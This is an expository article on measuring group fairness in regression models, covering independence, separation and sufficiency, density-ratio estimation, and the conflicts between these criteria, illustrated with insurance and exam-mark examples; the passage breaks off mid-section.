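# Independence, Separation and Sufficiency in Regression: Three Group-Fairness Criteria and Their Estimation with Density Ratios

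## Why is group fairness harder to measure for a predicted number than for a yes-or-no decision?

A predictive model meets a given definition of group fairness when a chosen statistic of its predictions is equal for two groups. Most research on group fairness concerns classification, where the model outputs a category, such as granting or refusing a loan. A regression model outputs a number, such as an insurance premium, a credit limit or a student's expected grade.

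Three criteria cover most definitions of group fairness for either kind of model. Independence means that predictions have the same distribution in every group. Separation means that, among people with the same true outcome, predictions have the same distribution in every group. Sufficiency means that, among people with the same prediction, true outcomes have the same distribution in every group. If the predictions are yes or no, an auditor can check all three criteria by counting. If the prediction is a number, counting no longer works, and the auditor has to rely on estimation instead.

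### The notation, with an insurer as the example

Suppose a health insurer predicts what each customer's medical care will cost next year. The target, Y, is the cost on the insurer's records at the end of that year. The prediction, or score, S, is the number the model gave beforehand. The sensitive attribute, A, is the customer's group, here 0 for men and 1 for women. One customer's record might be Y = $8,412, S = $7,950, A = 1. These three columns are enough for an audit. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) point out in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* that the predictor can remain a black box, or even include human decisions.

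A distribution describes how probability spreads over the possible values of a variable. If 50 customers in 100 cost less than $5,000, 30 cost between $5,000 and $10,000, and 20 cost more, those shares roughly describe the distribution of Y. Costs can take so many values that the probability of any exact figure is close to zero, so statisticians work with density, which is probability per unit. If 10% of customers cost between $4,000 and $5,000, the average density over that range is 0.10 / 1,000, or 0.0001 per dollar. Statisticians can compare two groups by dividing one group's density by the other's. If 12% of women and 8% of men fall in that range, the ratio of women's average density to men's is 1.5.

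A conditional distribution is the distribution of a variable within a subset. Suppose 24% of all customers have a prediction above $10,000, but the figure is 80% among the costliest 20% of customers and 10% among the rest. The 80% and 10% figures describe the distribution of S given Y. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the distribution of the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable if this holds at every value of the third. Variables can be dependent overall but conditionally independent, as the next example shows.

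### Auditing a yes-or-no decision

Let the insurer now do something simpler. It flags the customers it expects to be expensive, and at the end of the year it notes whether they were. With 100 women and 100 men, the results might be these:

| Outcome and decision | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive, flagged | 48 | 16 |
| Expensive, not flagged | 12 | 4 |
| Not expensive, flagged | 4 | 8 |
| Not expensive, not flagged | 36 | 72 |

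The insurer flagged 52% of the women and 24% of the men, so the flag is not independent of sex. But it flagged 80% of the expensive customers in both groups (48 of 60 women, 16 of 20 men) and 10% of the inexpensive ones in both. Separation therefore holds, because the flag is independent of sex given the outcome. The overall gap comes entirely from the larger share of women who were expensive. Sufficiency fails because 92% of the flagged women turned out to be expensive, compared with 67% of the flagged men.

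The audit in the example required only eight numbers and some division. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) note in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness, that when all three variables are binary, eight numbers specify the joint distribution and so determine whether each of these criteria holds. In the example, 80% is the true positive rate and 10% is the false positive rate. For a yes-or-no decision, separation means that both rates are equal across groups.

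Even for a yes-or-no decision, the measured rate has sampling error. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026) gives its variance as μ(1 − μ)/n, where μ is the true rate and n is the number of people in the denominator. For a rate of 80%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for the 60 expensive women and about 9 for the 20 expensive men. The error grows as the denominator shrinks, and with a continuous target the denominator falls to one person or none.

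### Why counting fails for a number

In the example of costs in dollars, an auditor checking separation by counting would compare the predictions for women who cost $8,412 with those for men who cost $8,412. The file probably contains only one such customer. If that customer is a woman, the men's rate has a denominator of zero. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, say that most classification measures do not carry over to regression partly because the same value may not occur even twice in the data. Sufficiency has the same problem with predictions, because it compares people whose predictions match. Rounded targets, such as grades, do repeat, but a model's predictions of them often do not.

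Independence is the easiest of the three criteria to measure because it needs no matching. An auditor can count the share of each group with predictions below $5,000, below $6,000 and so on, and report the largest gap between the two groups' shares. Statisticians call this gap the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, and Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024), in *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, list it among the tools that researchers have applied to fair regression. Separation and sufficiency are harder to measure because they require comparing people who have the same actual outcome or the same prediction, respectively.

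One remedy is to divide the range into bins and count the cases in each. *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information* (Steinberg, Reid and colleagues, 2020) reports that Agarwal, Dudík and Wu did this in 2019 for independence, which requires binning only the prediction. For separation, binning can make a model that satisfies the criterion appear to violate it. Suppose a model predicts every customer's cost perfectly, so that S equals Y. It satisfies separation because customers with equal costs get equal predictions. But if one bin holds everyone who cost between $5,000 and $15,000, and the women in it averaged $11,000 and the men $8,000, then the women's predictions are $3,000 higher on average, and the auditor wrongly reports a violation.

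Narrower bins reduce that error but soon leave too few people in each cell. Twenty bins for Y, twenty for S and two groups make 800 cells. With 1,300 customers, there would be fewer than two per cell on average, and many cells would be empty because costs cluster. Halving the bin widths for both Y and S makes 3,200 cells.

The other obvious remedy is to estimate each group's density as a smooth curve and compare the curves. Steinberg and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the curve. The analyst can assume a shape, such as the bell curve, and fit it to the data. But medical costs have a long upper tail, and a bell curve fitted to them may put probability on negative costs. The analyst can instead use kernel density estimation, which places a small bump on each record and adds the bumps up. Bump width raises the same problem as bin width, because wide bumps blur real differences and narrow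 ones make chance variation look like real structure.

Dividing one estimated density by another can magnify small errors. Suppose both groups have a true density of 0.00001 per dollar in the upper tail, and the estimates are 0.000015 for women and 0.000005 for men. Each estimate is off by only 0.000005, but their ratio is 3 instead of 1. Separation requires more estimates, because the density of S given Y is itself a ratio, the joint density of S and Y divided by the density of Y. Comparing two groups therefore requires four estimated densities.

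A third option is to compare averages instead of whole distributions, as several methods do. Steinberg and colleagues object that averages miss differences in spread, which can also do harm. For example, among customers who actually cost $10,000, the men's predictions might all lie between $9,500 and $10,500, evenly around $10,000, while half of the women are predicted to cost $6,000 and half $14,000. The two averages are equal, but a premium set from these predictions would overcharge half of the women by $4,000.

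### From test scores to density ratios

The earliest work on group fairness used averages and straight lines. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether aptitude tests discriminated against Black students. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased for or against a group if its predictions were consistently wrong for members of that group. The test was used to predict college grades, so this was a regression problem from the start. Cleary checked whether one line relating test scores to grades could serve both groups. She found no significant difference between the groups' lines at two eastern colleges, but at a third, in the southwest, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to achieve. A journal article with the same main title, Cleary (1968), followed.

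In 1971 Richard Darlington expressed Cleary's rule and the competing rules all in terms of how strongly test scores may correlate with group membership. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, match his four rules to the modern criteria. Here ρ(A,S) is the correlation between group and score, and the other pairs use the same notation. The table applies the rules to a correlation of 0.2 between group and target, the value in Darlington's graph, and an assumed correlation of 0.5 between score and target.

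| Darlington's value for ρ(A,S) | In this example | Closest modern criterion |
|---|---|---|
| ρ(A,Y) / ρ(S,Y) | 0.4 | Sufficiency |
| ρ(A,Y) | 0.2 | None |
| ρ(A,Y) × ρ(S,Y) | 0.1 | Separation |
| 0 | 0 | Independence |

The rules disagree about what makes a test fair. They are also weaker than the modern criteria because correlation measures only straight-line association. For the $10,000 customers above, the correlation between sex and prediction is exactly zero. Hutchinson and Mitchell find the rules equivalent to the modern criteria only when the variables follow a joint normal distribution. Unlike densities, though, correlations are easy to calculate from a small sample.

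Interest in such definitions had largely faded by the end of the 1970s. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one of them in 1973, later wrote that the research had produced no generally agreed way to tell whether a test is fair. Machine-learning researchers returned to the question from about 2011, mostly for classification, and proposed dozens of criteria. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduced these to essentially three, which they called independence, separation and sufficiency. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) still treats most group measures as equivalent to one of the three.

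In 2020, Steinberg and colleagues used density ratios to apply the three criteria to regression. They wrote each criterion as one group's density divided by the other's, a ratio that equals 1 everywhere when the criterion holds. They used a group classifier to estimate this ratio without estimating either density. The classifier is an auxiliary model that takes a record's numbers and outputs the probability that the record comes from group 1. The idea is attractive because group membership remains a yes-or-no question even when Y and S are continuous.

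Xi and Yu wrote in 2025 that no consensus on fairness measures for regression had emerged. Xi and colleagues object that the auxiliary models used to estimate density ratios may add their own errors and biases to the audit. They instead compare people in pairs, counting how often the model correctly ranks which of two customers cost more. This method doesn't require densities, but the proof that its criterion is equivalent to separation covers only binary classification, not regression.

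### The three datasets behind most of the evidence

Tests of these methods rely heavily on three public datasets. The sizes below come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement* (Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad, 2025), except the exact number of communities, which comes from Steinberg and colleagues.

| Dataset | Records | Target (Y) | Groups (A) |
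|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | About 20,000 students | Grade point average | Race |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 US communities | Level of violent crime | Whether more than half the population is Black |
| Insurance | About 1,300 people | Medical insurance cost | Gender |

The Law School dataset comes from a national study of bar passage by the Law School Admission Council. It is the only one of the three datasets large enough for fine bins. The grid of 800 cells would hold about 25 students per cell on average, compared with 2.5 communities or 1.6 insurance customers in the other two. Some experiments use only part of the data. Steinberg and colleagues drew a random sample of 5,000 students so that they could try many settings of each model.

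Each record in Communities and Crime describes a community rather than a person, using 128 census features such as average income and unemployment. A community that is 51% Black and one that is 49% Black fall into different groups, even if they are otherwise alike. A disparity between the groups is a disparity between communities, and it may not hold between their Black and white residents. Steinberg and colleagues describe the target as the number of reported violent crimes, while Almajed and colleagues describe it as the percentage of violent crime. This difference matters when comparing results, because a count rises with a community's population, while a rate may not.

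## What do independence, separation and sufficiency each require?

The three criteria differ in whom they compare. Here p(s | A=1) is the density of predictions in group 1, and p(s | y, A=1) is the density among members of that group whose target is y. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given".

- Independence, S ⊥ A, requires p(s | A=1) = p(s | A=0) at every prediction s.
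- Separation, S ⊥ A | Y, requires p(s | y, A=1) = p(s | y, A=0) at every prediction s and every target y.
- Sufficiency, Y ⊥ A | S, requires p(y | s, A=1) = p(y | s, A=0) at every target y and every prediction s.

Many papers call independence "demographic parity" and separation "equalized odds". Sufficiency is close to calibration, which also requires each prediction to equal the average target among the people who receive it. For example, people with a prediction of 70 must have an average target of 70.

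Each criterion also limits what an outsider could infer about a person's group. Under independence, the prediction reveals nothing about the group. Under separation, the prediction reveals nothing more about the group to someone who already knows the target. In *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, Xu (2026) says that under separation, only information shared by the group and the target can justify a link between the prediction and the group. Under sufficiency, the target reveals nothing more about the group to someone who already knows the prediction. Hutchinson and Mitchell call separation and sufficiency converses because swapping the prediction S and the target Y turns one into the other.

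A scatter plot can illustrate all three criteria. Each dot is a person, with the target on the horizontal axis, the prediction on the vertical axis and a color for each of the two groups. Independence holds if the two colors have the same distribution of heights across the whole plot. Separation holds if they have the same distribution of heights within every thin vertical slice, where people have nearly the same target. Sufficiency holds if they have the same distribution of horizontal positions within every thin horizontal slice, where people have nearly the same prediction.

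Steinberg and colleagues drew this plot for a linear model of violent crime in US communities that they had trained almost entirely for accuracy. Within a vertical slice, the model predicted more crime for majority-Black communities than for other communities with the same recorded crime. Separation therefore failed, but sufficiency almost held.

The meaning of separation and sufficiency also depends on which variable an auditor uses as Y. Telukunta, Nadendla and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models*, define all three criteria for a tool that advises transplant surgeons on kidney offers. The tool predicts how long a patient will wait for another offer and how likely the patient is to die first. But they use the surgeon's decision to accept or refuse the current offer as Y, not the patient's actual wait or survival. Their version of separation therefore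 compares patients whose surgeons made the same decision. A tool could meet that criterion and still predict longer waits for one group among patients who went on to wait equally long.

### Three predictions of an exam mark

Suppose a model predicts exam marks, Y, for two equally large groups of students. Marks are normally distributed with variance 100 in each group, but the mean is 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1. The prediction S1 is the most accurate possible from the available features. It explains half of the variance within each group, so Y = S1 + noise, where the noise has mean 0 and variance 50 and is independent of both S1 and the group.

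Two other predictions are adjustments of S1. With m for the mean mark of the student's own group,

S2 = 2·S1 − m

S3 = S1 − m + 55

For a student in group 1 with S1 = 66, S2 is 72 and S3 is 61. The table gives the means for group 0 and then group 1.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction, all students | 50, 60 | 50, 60 | 55, 55 |
| Mean prediction, students with a mark of 70 | 60, 65 | 70, 70 | 65, 60 |
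| Mean mark, students with a prediction of 70 | 70, 70 | 60, 65 | 65, 75 |
| Criterion satisfied | Sufficiency | Separation | Independence |
| Mean squared error | 50 | 100 | 75 |

Comparing means is enough here, because every distribution in the comparison is normal and has the same variance in both groups.

S1 satisfies sufficiency because students with the same S1 differ in their marks only through noise, which has the same distribution in both groups. Its mean squared error is the variance of that noise, 50. Independence fails because the average S1 differs by 10 points between the groups. Separation fails because the average S1 differs by 5 points between students in different groups who have the same mark. For example, a mark of 70 is 20 points above the mean in group 0. S1 and the noise have the same variance within the group, so on average each accounts for half of the 20 points,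 and the average S1 of these students is 60. In group 1 a mark of 70 is 10 points above the mean, so the average S1 is 65. In general, the average S1 at mark y is (y + m)/2, where m is the group's mean mark, so the gap is 5 points at every mark. The variance of S1 among students with the same mark is 25 in both groups.

The doubling in S2 undoes that halving. Among students with a mark of y, S2 has mean 2·(y + m)/2 − m = y and variance 4 × 25 = 100 in both groups. Separation therefore holds, and the mean squared error is 100. The group means of S2 are still 10 points apart. Sufficiency now fails, because a student with S2 = s has an expected mark of S1 = (s + m)/2. At equal predictions, the average mark is 5 points higher in group 1.

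S3 has a mean of 55 and a variance of 50 in both groups, so independence holds. In a group with mean mark m, the average prediction at a mark of y is (y − m)/2 + 55. This is 5 points lower in group 1, so separation fails. The average mark at a prediction of s is s + m − 55. This is 10 points higher in group 1, so sufficiency fails. On average, S3 is 5 points too low for group 1 and 5 points too high for group 0, which adds 5² = 25 to the noise variance and gives a mean squared error of 75.

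The error of 75 is the minimum possible under independence, but the errors for the other criteria are not necessarily minimums. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020) prove in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* that the most accurate prediction under independence comes from matching ranks. For each person, this method takes the S1 value at that person's rank in their own group and the S1 value at the same rank in the other group, then averages the two, weighted by group size. For example, a student in group 1 with S1 = 66 has the same rank as a student in group 0 with S1 = 56, and the average is 61, which equals S3.

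An error of 100 is far above the minimum possible under separation. Replacing S2 with 55 + (5/9)·(S2 − 55), which multiplies each prediction's distance from 55 by 5/9, preserves separation because the formula is the same for both groups. This cuts the error to about 56, well below the 75 under independence. But the average prediction for students with a mark of 70 falls from 70 to about 63.

Sufficiency also does not guarantee accuracy. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes it as a measure of how fully a prediction uses the relevant information. That description fits S1. But a model that predicts 50 for everyone in group 0 and 60 for everyone in group 1 has an error of 100 and still satisfies sufficiency, because no horizontal slice contains both groups to compare.

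### Adjustments that need the student's group

The formulas for S2 and S3 contain the group mean, so whoever applies them must know each student's group. When S1 = 66, S3 is 71 for a student in group 0 and 61 for a student in group 1. Computing S1 may not require the group if the other features already account for the ten-point difference.

Such adjustments can be illegal. Hutchinson and Mitchell recount that in 1981 the US Employment Service began scoring people by their percentile within their own ethnic group, which is called race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. S3 ranks students in the same order as race-norming would, because it depends only on how far each student is above or below their own group's mean.

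Separation can be hard to achieve even when the model can use the group. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, study predictions that are a weighted sum of a feature and the sensitive attribute. When the noise and the feature's variation within groups are both normal, exactly one ratio of the two weights gives separation. In the exam example, that ratio means subtracting 5 points from S1 for everyone in group 1, and S2 is a rescaled version of the result. They prove that if either distribution is not normal and the target depends on both the feature and the group, no weighted sum that uses the feature can satisfy separation. The proof treats the sensitive attribute as continuous, such as the share of a district's residents who belong to an ethnic group. Real data are rarely exactly normal, so linear models will probably violate separation at least slightly.

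Separation is hard to satisfy with nonlinear formulas too. Tang and Zhang show that a fixed formula satisfies it only under restrictive conditions on the data. For example, if the features are already independent of the group given the target, any formula that uses only those features satisfies separation. They also prove that adding randomness to the predictions makes separation possible under mild assumptions, but two people with identical records can then get different predictions.

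### Weaker versions of the criteria

Xu observes that many methods for enforcing separation match only the groups' means or similar summaries, mostly because they were built for binary classification. Comparing means is enough for a yes-or-no prediction, because the mean is the share of yeses, which determines the whole distribution.

Groups with the same mean numerical prediction can differ in spread, as they did with the insurance premiums, and a cutoff can then treat them very differently. If we double each group 1 student's distance from 55 in S3 and leave group 0 unchanged, both groups still have a mean prediction of 55, but the standard deviation is 7.1 in group 0 and 14.1 in group 1. If the school then offers an advanced course to everyone with a prediction above 70, it will admit 1.7% of group 0 and 14.4% of group 1. Steinberg and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the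 groups' predictions had different variances. A classifier given each person's target and prediction could identify the group with a balanced accuracy of 76%, against 50% for guessing.

Unequal variances also matter for sufficiency, even for the most accurate model possible. Suppose S1 is still correct on average in both groups, but the noise has a variance of 200 in group 1 instead of 50. Students with a prediction of 70 then average 70 in both groups, but about 8% of those in group 0 get a mark above 80, compared with 24% in group 1. Steinberg and colleagues explain the near-sufficiency of their crime model by arguing that a flexible enough model should capture all the information related to race. That argument supports equal average targets at equal predictions, but not the equal spreads that full sufficiency also requires.

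Another common summary is the share of each group above a threshold. It suits decisions that depend on one cutoff, but it can miss large differences between the groups elsewhere in the distribution. In the example with doubled distances, exactly half of each group is above 55, so an auditor who checked only that threshold would find no difference.

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, propose a compromise between parity at a single threshold and full independence. They require the groups to have the same distribution of predictions above a chosen threshold and the same share of people below it, but let the predictions below it differ in any way. If the threshold is so low that nobody is below it, the requirement becomes full independence. One of their examples is a hospital that uses predicted risk to choose patients for intensive monitoring, where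 equal treatment may matter mainly among high-risk patients.

The weaker requirement also reduces accuracy less. Suppose the school sets the threshold at 55 and wants half of each group above it. By the formula that Le Nhat and colleagues derive, the best prediction is S3 for the upper half of each group and S1 for the lower half, except that any S1 above 55 in the lower half becomes 55. The mean squared error is about 64, compared with 75 for S3. The exception affects only group 1, where about a quarter of the students get a prediction of exactly 55.

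The oldest weaker versions use partial correlations. The partial correlation of two variables given a third is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each its best straight-line prediction based on the third. Darlington's 1971 rule for sufficiency requires the partial correlation of group and target given the prediction to be zero, and the 1971 rule for separation requires the partial correlation of group and prediction given the target to be zero.

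The rules work in the exam example because every relationship within a group is a straight line, with the same slope and spread in both groups. The correlation between group and mark is 0.45. The rule for sufficiency allows S1 a correlation of 0.58 with group, and the rule for separation allows S2 a correlation of 0.33. S1 and S2 have these correlations.

Without those conditions, the correlation can be zero even when the full criterion is violated, as in the insurance example, and the rules can also reject a prediction that meets the criterion. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that sufficiency does not imply a zero partial correlation. For example, if S1 is replaced with its cube, the same students still share a prediction, so sufficiency still holds. But the relationship between prediction and mark is now a curve, and a straight line fitted to it leaves errors that can correlate with group.

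### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that checking a finite number of thresholds is not enough to certify independence when the score can take infinitely many values. A score can pass every check and still violate independence at a threshold that was not checked.

Suppose an auditor checks thresholds at 10, 20, 30, ..., 90. Each ten-point interval contains the same share of each group, but group 0's predictions are spread over the lower half of the interval and group 1's over the upper half. Every check passes, even though group 1's predictions are 5 points higher on average. Adding thresholds at 5, 15, 25, ... would reveal the gap. But the same arrangement within five-point intervals would pass every check on the longer list too, with an average gap of 2.5 points.

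The general proof works by counting equations and unknowns. Each check on the list compares the two groups' averages of some function of the score. For a threshold, the function is 1 above it and 0 below. We start with identical groups and a list of m checks, choose m + 2 separate regions in which scores occur, and raise or lower group 1's density by some factor in each region. These m + 2 changes must solve m linear equations to keep every check satisfied, and one more to keep the total probability at 1. With m + 1 such equations and m + 2 unknowns, there is always a nonzero solution. If the changes are small enough that no density becomes negative, the two groups then have different distributions that pass every check.

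The same argument applies to separation, except that the changes are made only among people with the same outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola treat yes-or-no outcomes, so they have two sets of people to consider. A numerical target has a separate set for every value, and each set needs its own comparison.

However, if a score has only d possible values, d − 1 well-chosen checks are enough to certify independence. A model that predicts whole marks from 0 to 100 has 101 possible values, so 100 thresholds are enough. The theorem also doesn't imply that the difference an auditor misses is large. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the largest difference that can be missed shrinks as checks are added, provided the checks follow the directions in which the data vary most. They tried this on the features of defendants in the data behind COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use to predict reoffending. After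 two such checks, the remaining difference between Black and white defendants was too small to measure.

Checking every threshold is enough to establish independence. Chzhen and colleagues define the criterion as a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance of zero between the groups, where the distance is the largest gap between their shares of predictions above any threshold. In a sample, these shares change only at the predicted values, so an auditor can find the largest gap exactly, and the only remaining error is sampling error.

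## Can one model satisfy more than one criterion?

If the target has the same distribution in both groups, one model can satisfy all three criteria, and a perfect predictor always does. If the distributions differ, independence and sufficiency can never hold together, and separation and sufficiency can hold together only for unusual predictions, such as perfect ones. Independence and separation can still both hold when the target is a number, but never for a useful prediction of a yes-or-no target.

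### Independence and sufficiency

Suppose a prediction satisfies both criteria. The density of a target y in group a is an average over the predictions that members of the group receive:

p(y | A=a) = ∫ p(y | s, A=a) p(s | A=a) ds

Sufficiency makes the first factor inside the integral equal in both groups, and independence makes the second factor equal. The integral is therefore equal in both groups, so there is no target gap. The proof requires no assumptions about the model's accuracy or the shape of the distributions.

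The same argument applied to averages shows how large the violation must be. In the exam example, the groups' mean marks are 50 and 60. If a prediction has the same distribution in both groups, then group 1's marks must be higher at equal predictions, by 10 points on average. For S3, the difference is 10 points at every predicted value. For another independent prediction, the difference could be smaller at some values, but it would then have to be larger at others.

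### Separation and sufficiency

Density ratios give a short proof that these two criteria conflict. Under separation, the joint density of s and y in group a is p(s | y) p(y | A=a). Dividing group 1's joint density by group 0's cancels the first factor and leaves the ratio for the target alone. Under sufficiency, the joint density is p(y | s) p(s | A=a), and the same division leaves the ratio for the prediction alone. If both criteria hold, then for every pair of s and y that occurs,

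p(y | A=1) / p(y | A=0) = p(s | A=1) / p(s | A=0)

In the exam example, the left side is 1.65 at a mark of 60 and 4.48 at a mark of 70. If some students with a prediction of 65 get 60 and others get 70, the right side at 65 would have to equal both 1.65 and 4.48, which is impossible. So when every combination of s and y is possible, the left side must be the same at every y. Both densities integrate to 1, so that shared value is 1 and there is no target gap.

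Perfect prediction is an exception because most combinations of prediction and mark never occur. If S = Y, a prediction of 65 occurs only with a mark of 65, so the ratio can differ from one mark to the next.

*Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) proves that the conflict holds for targets with any number of categories, without assuming that every combination can occur. It requires only one prediction that can occur with every target category and also occurs in a group whose target distribution differs from the overall one. The insurer's flag in the first example is such a prediction, because some flagged customers turned out to be expensive and others did not.

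This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been rated higher risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. ProPublica described a failure of separation, while the company claimed a form of sufficiency. Both claims can be true when the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differ.

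Separation and sufficiency can also coexist without perfect prediction. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, give an example that amounts to three coin tosses. The coin is fair in group 0 and lands heads a quarter of the time in group 1. The target is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the prediction is the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads. Sufficiency holds because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely within each group. For example, a prediction of two heads leaves three possible sequences, each with probability 1/3 in both groups, so it doesn't identify the target.

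The example works because all sequences with the same number of heads have the same density ratio, so the prediction discards only details of the target that carry no information about the group. With exam marks, the density ratio rises steadily, so no two marks have the same ratio and there are no such details to discard. Any prediction that satisfied both criteria would have to determine the mark exactly.

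### Independence and separation

For a yes-or-no target, let q₁ and q₀ be the shares of groups 1 and 0 whose outcome is yes. If separation holds, the difference between the groups' shares receiving prediction s is

(q₁ − q₀) × [P(s | yes) − P(s | no)]

Independence requires this to be zero for every s. So either there is no target gap, or people with yes and no outcomes get the same distribution of predictions, which makes the predictions useless. In the insurer's example, 60% of women and 20% of men were expensive, and the insurer flagged 80% of expensive customers and 10% of the others. It therefore flagged 52% of women and 24% of men, a difference of 0.28, which equals the product 0.4 × 0.7.

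With a numerical target, group differences at various target values can cancel, so a model can satisfy both independence and separation. Suppose Y is uniform on [−1, 0] in group 0 and on [0, 1] in group 1, and the prediction is S = |Y|. Then S is uniform on [0, 1] in both groups, so independence holds. Separation holds because Y fixes S. Sufficiency fails because every nonzero prediction goes with opposite targets in the two groups. For example, a prediction of 0.3 goes with a target of −0.3 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1.

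The groups in this example share no target value except zero, so separation requires comparing almost nobody. But a model can also satisfy both criteria when the groups overlap. In the exam example, where they overlap at every mark, S = |Y − 55| satisfies both because 55 is midway between the group means.

Neither prediction is very useful, though. If the groups are equally large, the best guess of Y given |Y| is always 0, and the best guess of the mark given |Y − 55| is always 55. Using |Y| itself as the prediction gives a mean squared error of 2/3, twice that of predicting 0 for everyone.

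A prediction can satisfy both criteria and still be useful if the target gap is confined to distinctions that the model ignores. Suppose an insurer sorts customers by cost:

| Actual cost | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% |
| Medium | 40% | 20% |
| High | 40% | 40% |

If the model predicts "high" for 80% of high-cost customers and 10% of all others, regardless of sex, separation holds. If 40% of each sex is high-cost, independence also holds, because 38% of each sex gets that prediction.

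Grazioso and colleagues give the general condition for separation and independence to hold together when the target has k categories. Let M be the table of probabilities of each prediction given each target category, with one column per category. Each group has a list of differences between its target shares and the overall shares. Under separation, multiplying M by this list gives the differences between the group's prediction shares and the overall ones. Independence therefore requires the product to be zero for every group.

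That limits the rank of M, the number of its linearly independent columns. If the rank is k, multiplying M by a list of numbers gives zero only when all the numbers are zero, so there can be no target gap. If the rank is 1, all the columns are identical and the prediction is useless. The criteria can therefore coexist only if the rank is between 2 and k − 1, which is impossible when k = 2. In the insurance table, k is 3 and the rank is 2, because the model treats low and medium costs alike.

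Grazioso and colleagues expect this to be very rare in practice unless someone designs for it. The target gap comes from the population, while M varies with the model and even with the random numbers used in training.

For a continuous target, an integral replaces the matrix product. Let g(y) = p(y | A=1) − p(y | A=0). Under separation,

p(s | A=1) − p(s | A=0) = ∫ p(s | y) g(y) dy

Independence and separation both hold if the right side is zero at every s. If the only function g that makes it zero at every s is zero itself, the distribution of S given Y prevents both criteria from holding for any target gap. Statisticians call this kind of condition completeness.

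Completeness holds when S is a linear function of Y plus independent normal noise, as S2 is in the exam example. Each group's predictions are then distributed like its rescaled targets plus noise from the same normal distribution. Adding this noise can shrink a difference between two groups' distributions but never remove it, because the Fourier transform of a normal density is nowhere zero. This argument does not apply to the prediction |Y − 55|, which is not a linear function of the mark.

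A simpler argument covers many ordinary models. Suppose that the average prediction rises with the target and that, for any target value, a larger share of group 1 than of group 0 lies above it. If separation holds, group 1 must have a higher average prediction, so independence fails.

### How the gaps add up

These proofs concern exact satisfaction, which real models rarely achieve. Mutual information can measure partial satisfaction. The mutual information I(S;A) measures how much knowing the prediction S reduces uncertainty about the group A, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. The conditional mutual information I(S;A | Y) measures this reduction when the target Y is already known.

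Each criterion then has a gap that is zero when the criterion holds: I(S;A) for independence, I(S;A | Y) for separation and I(Y;A | S) for sufficiency. I(Y;A) measures the target gap. By the chain rule, the information that S and Y together give about A is the information from one of them plus whatever the other adds. Either can come first, so

I(S;A) + I(Y;A | S) = I(Y;A) + I(S;A | Y)

The independence gap plus the sufficiency gap equals the target gap plus the separation gap. The table gives these values for the exam example in bits, where 1 bit is the full uncertainty about which of two equally large groups a student belongs to.

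| | Independence gap | Sufficiency gap | Target gap | Separation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| S2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

The separation gap can't be negative, so the independence and sufficiency gaps always add up to at least the target gap. Changing the model can't lower this minimum, because the target gap doesn't depend on the predictions.

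The identity sets no such minimum for the other two pairs of criteria. For instance, separation and sufficiency can both nearly hold. If a prediction equals the exam mark plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, separation holds exactly and the sufficiency gap is about 0.001 bits. The impossibility proof still applies, but the conflict is negligible for a model this accurate.

Independence and separation can improve together up to a point. Suppose a school starts with S1 and gradually removes the 10-point difference between the groups' mean predictions. Halfway, the predictions are a rescaled version of S2, with the same gaps. The independence gap has fallen from 0.29 to 0.08 and the separation gap from 0.13 to zero. Removing the other half of the difference produces S3, where the independence gap is zero but the separation gap is back to 0.13. The sufficiency gap grows throughout.

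The identity fails for normalised values, which researchers often report because they run from 0 to 1. The usual normalisation divides each gap by its upper limit. For independence, this limit is the total uncertainty about the group; for separation, it is the uncertainty that remains once the target is known; and for sufficiency, it is the uncertainty that remains once the prediction is known. Because these denominators differ, normalising raises S1's separation gap from 0.13 to 0.15 but leaves its independence gap at 0.29, so the two sides of the identity no longer match. An auditor has to undo the normalisation before using the identity.

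### Partial compatibility in trained models

Hertweck and Räz, in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, tested whether reducing one gap during training also reduces the others. They wrote two of the gaps as sums with shared terms:

sufficiency gap = I(Y;S | A) − I(Y;S) + I(Y;A)

separation gap = I(Y;S | A) − I(Y;S) + I(S;A)

Subtracting one line from the other gives the identity again. The researchers expected the separation and independence gaps to move together, because the independence gap is a term in the separation gap. They also hoped the separation and sufficiency gaps would move together, because both contain I(Y;S | A) − I(Y;S).

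They trained logistic regression models with a penalty on one gap at a time, and varied its weight from 0 to 100. The data were 1,000 German credit records, 6,167 records from ProPublica's study of reoffending and 30,162 records of adult incomes. All three targets were yes or no.

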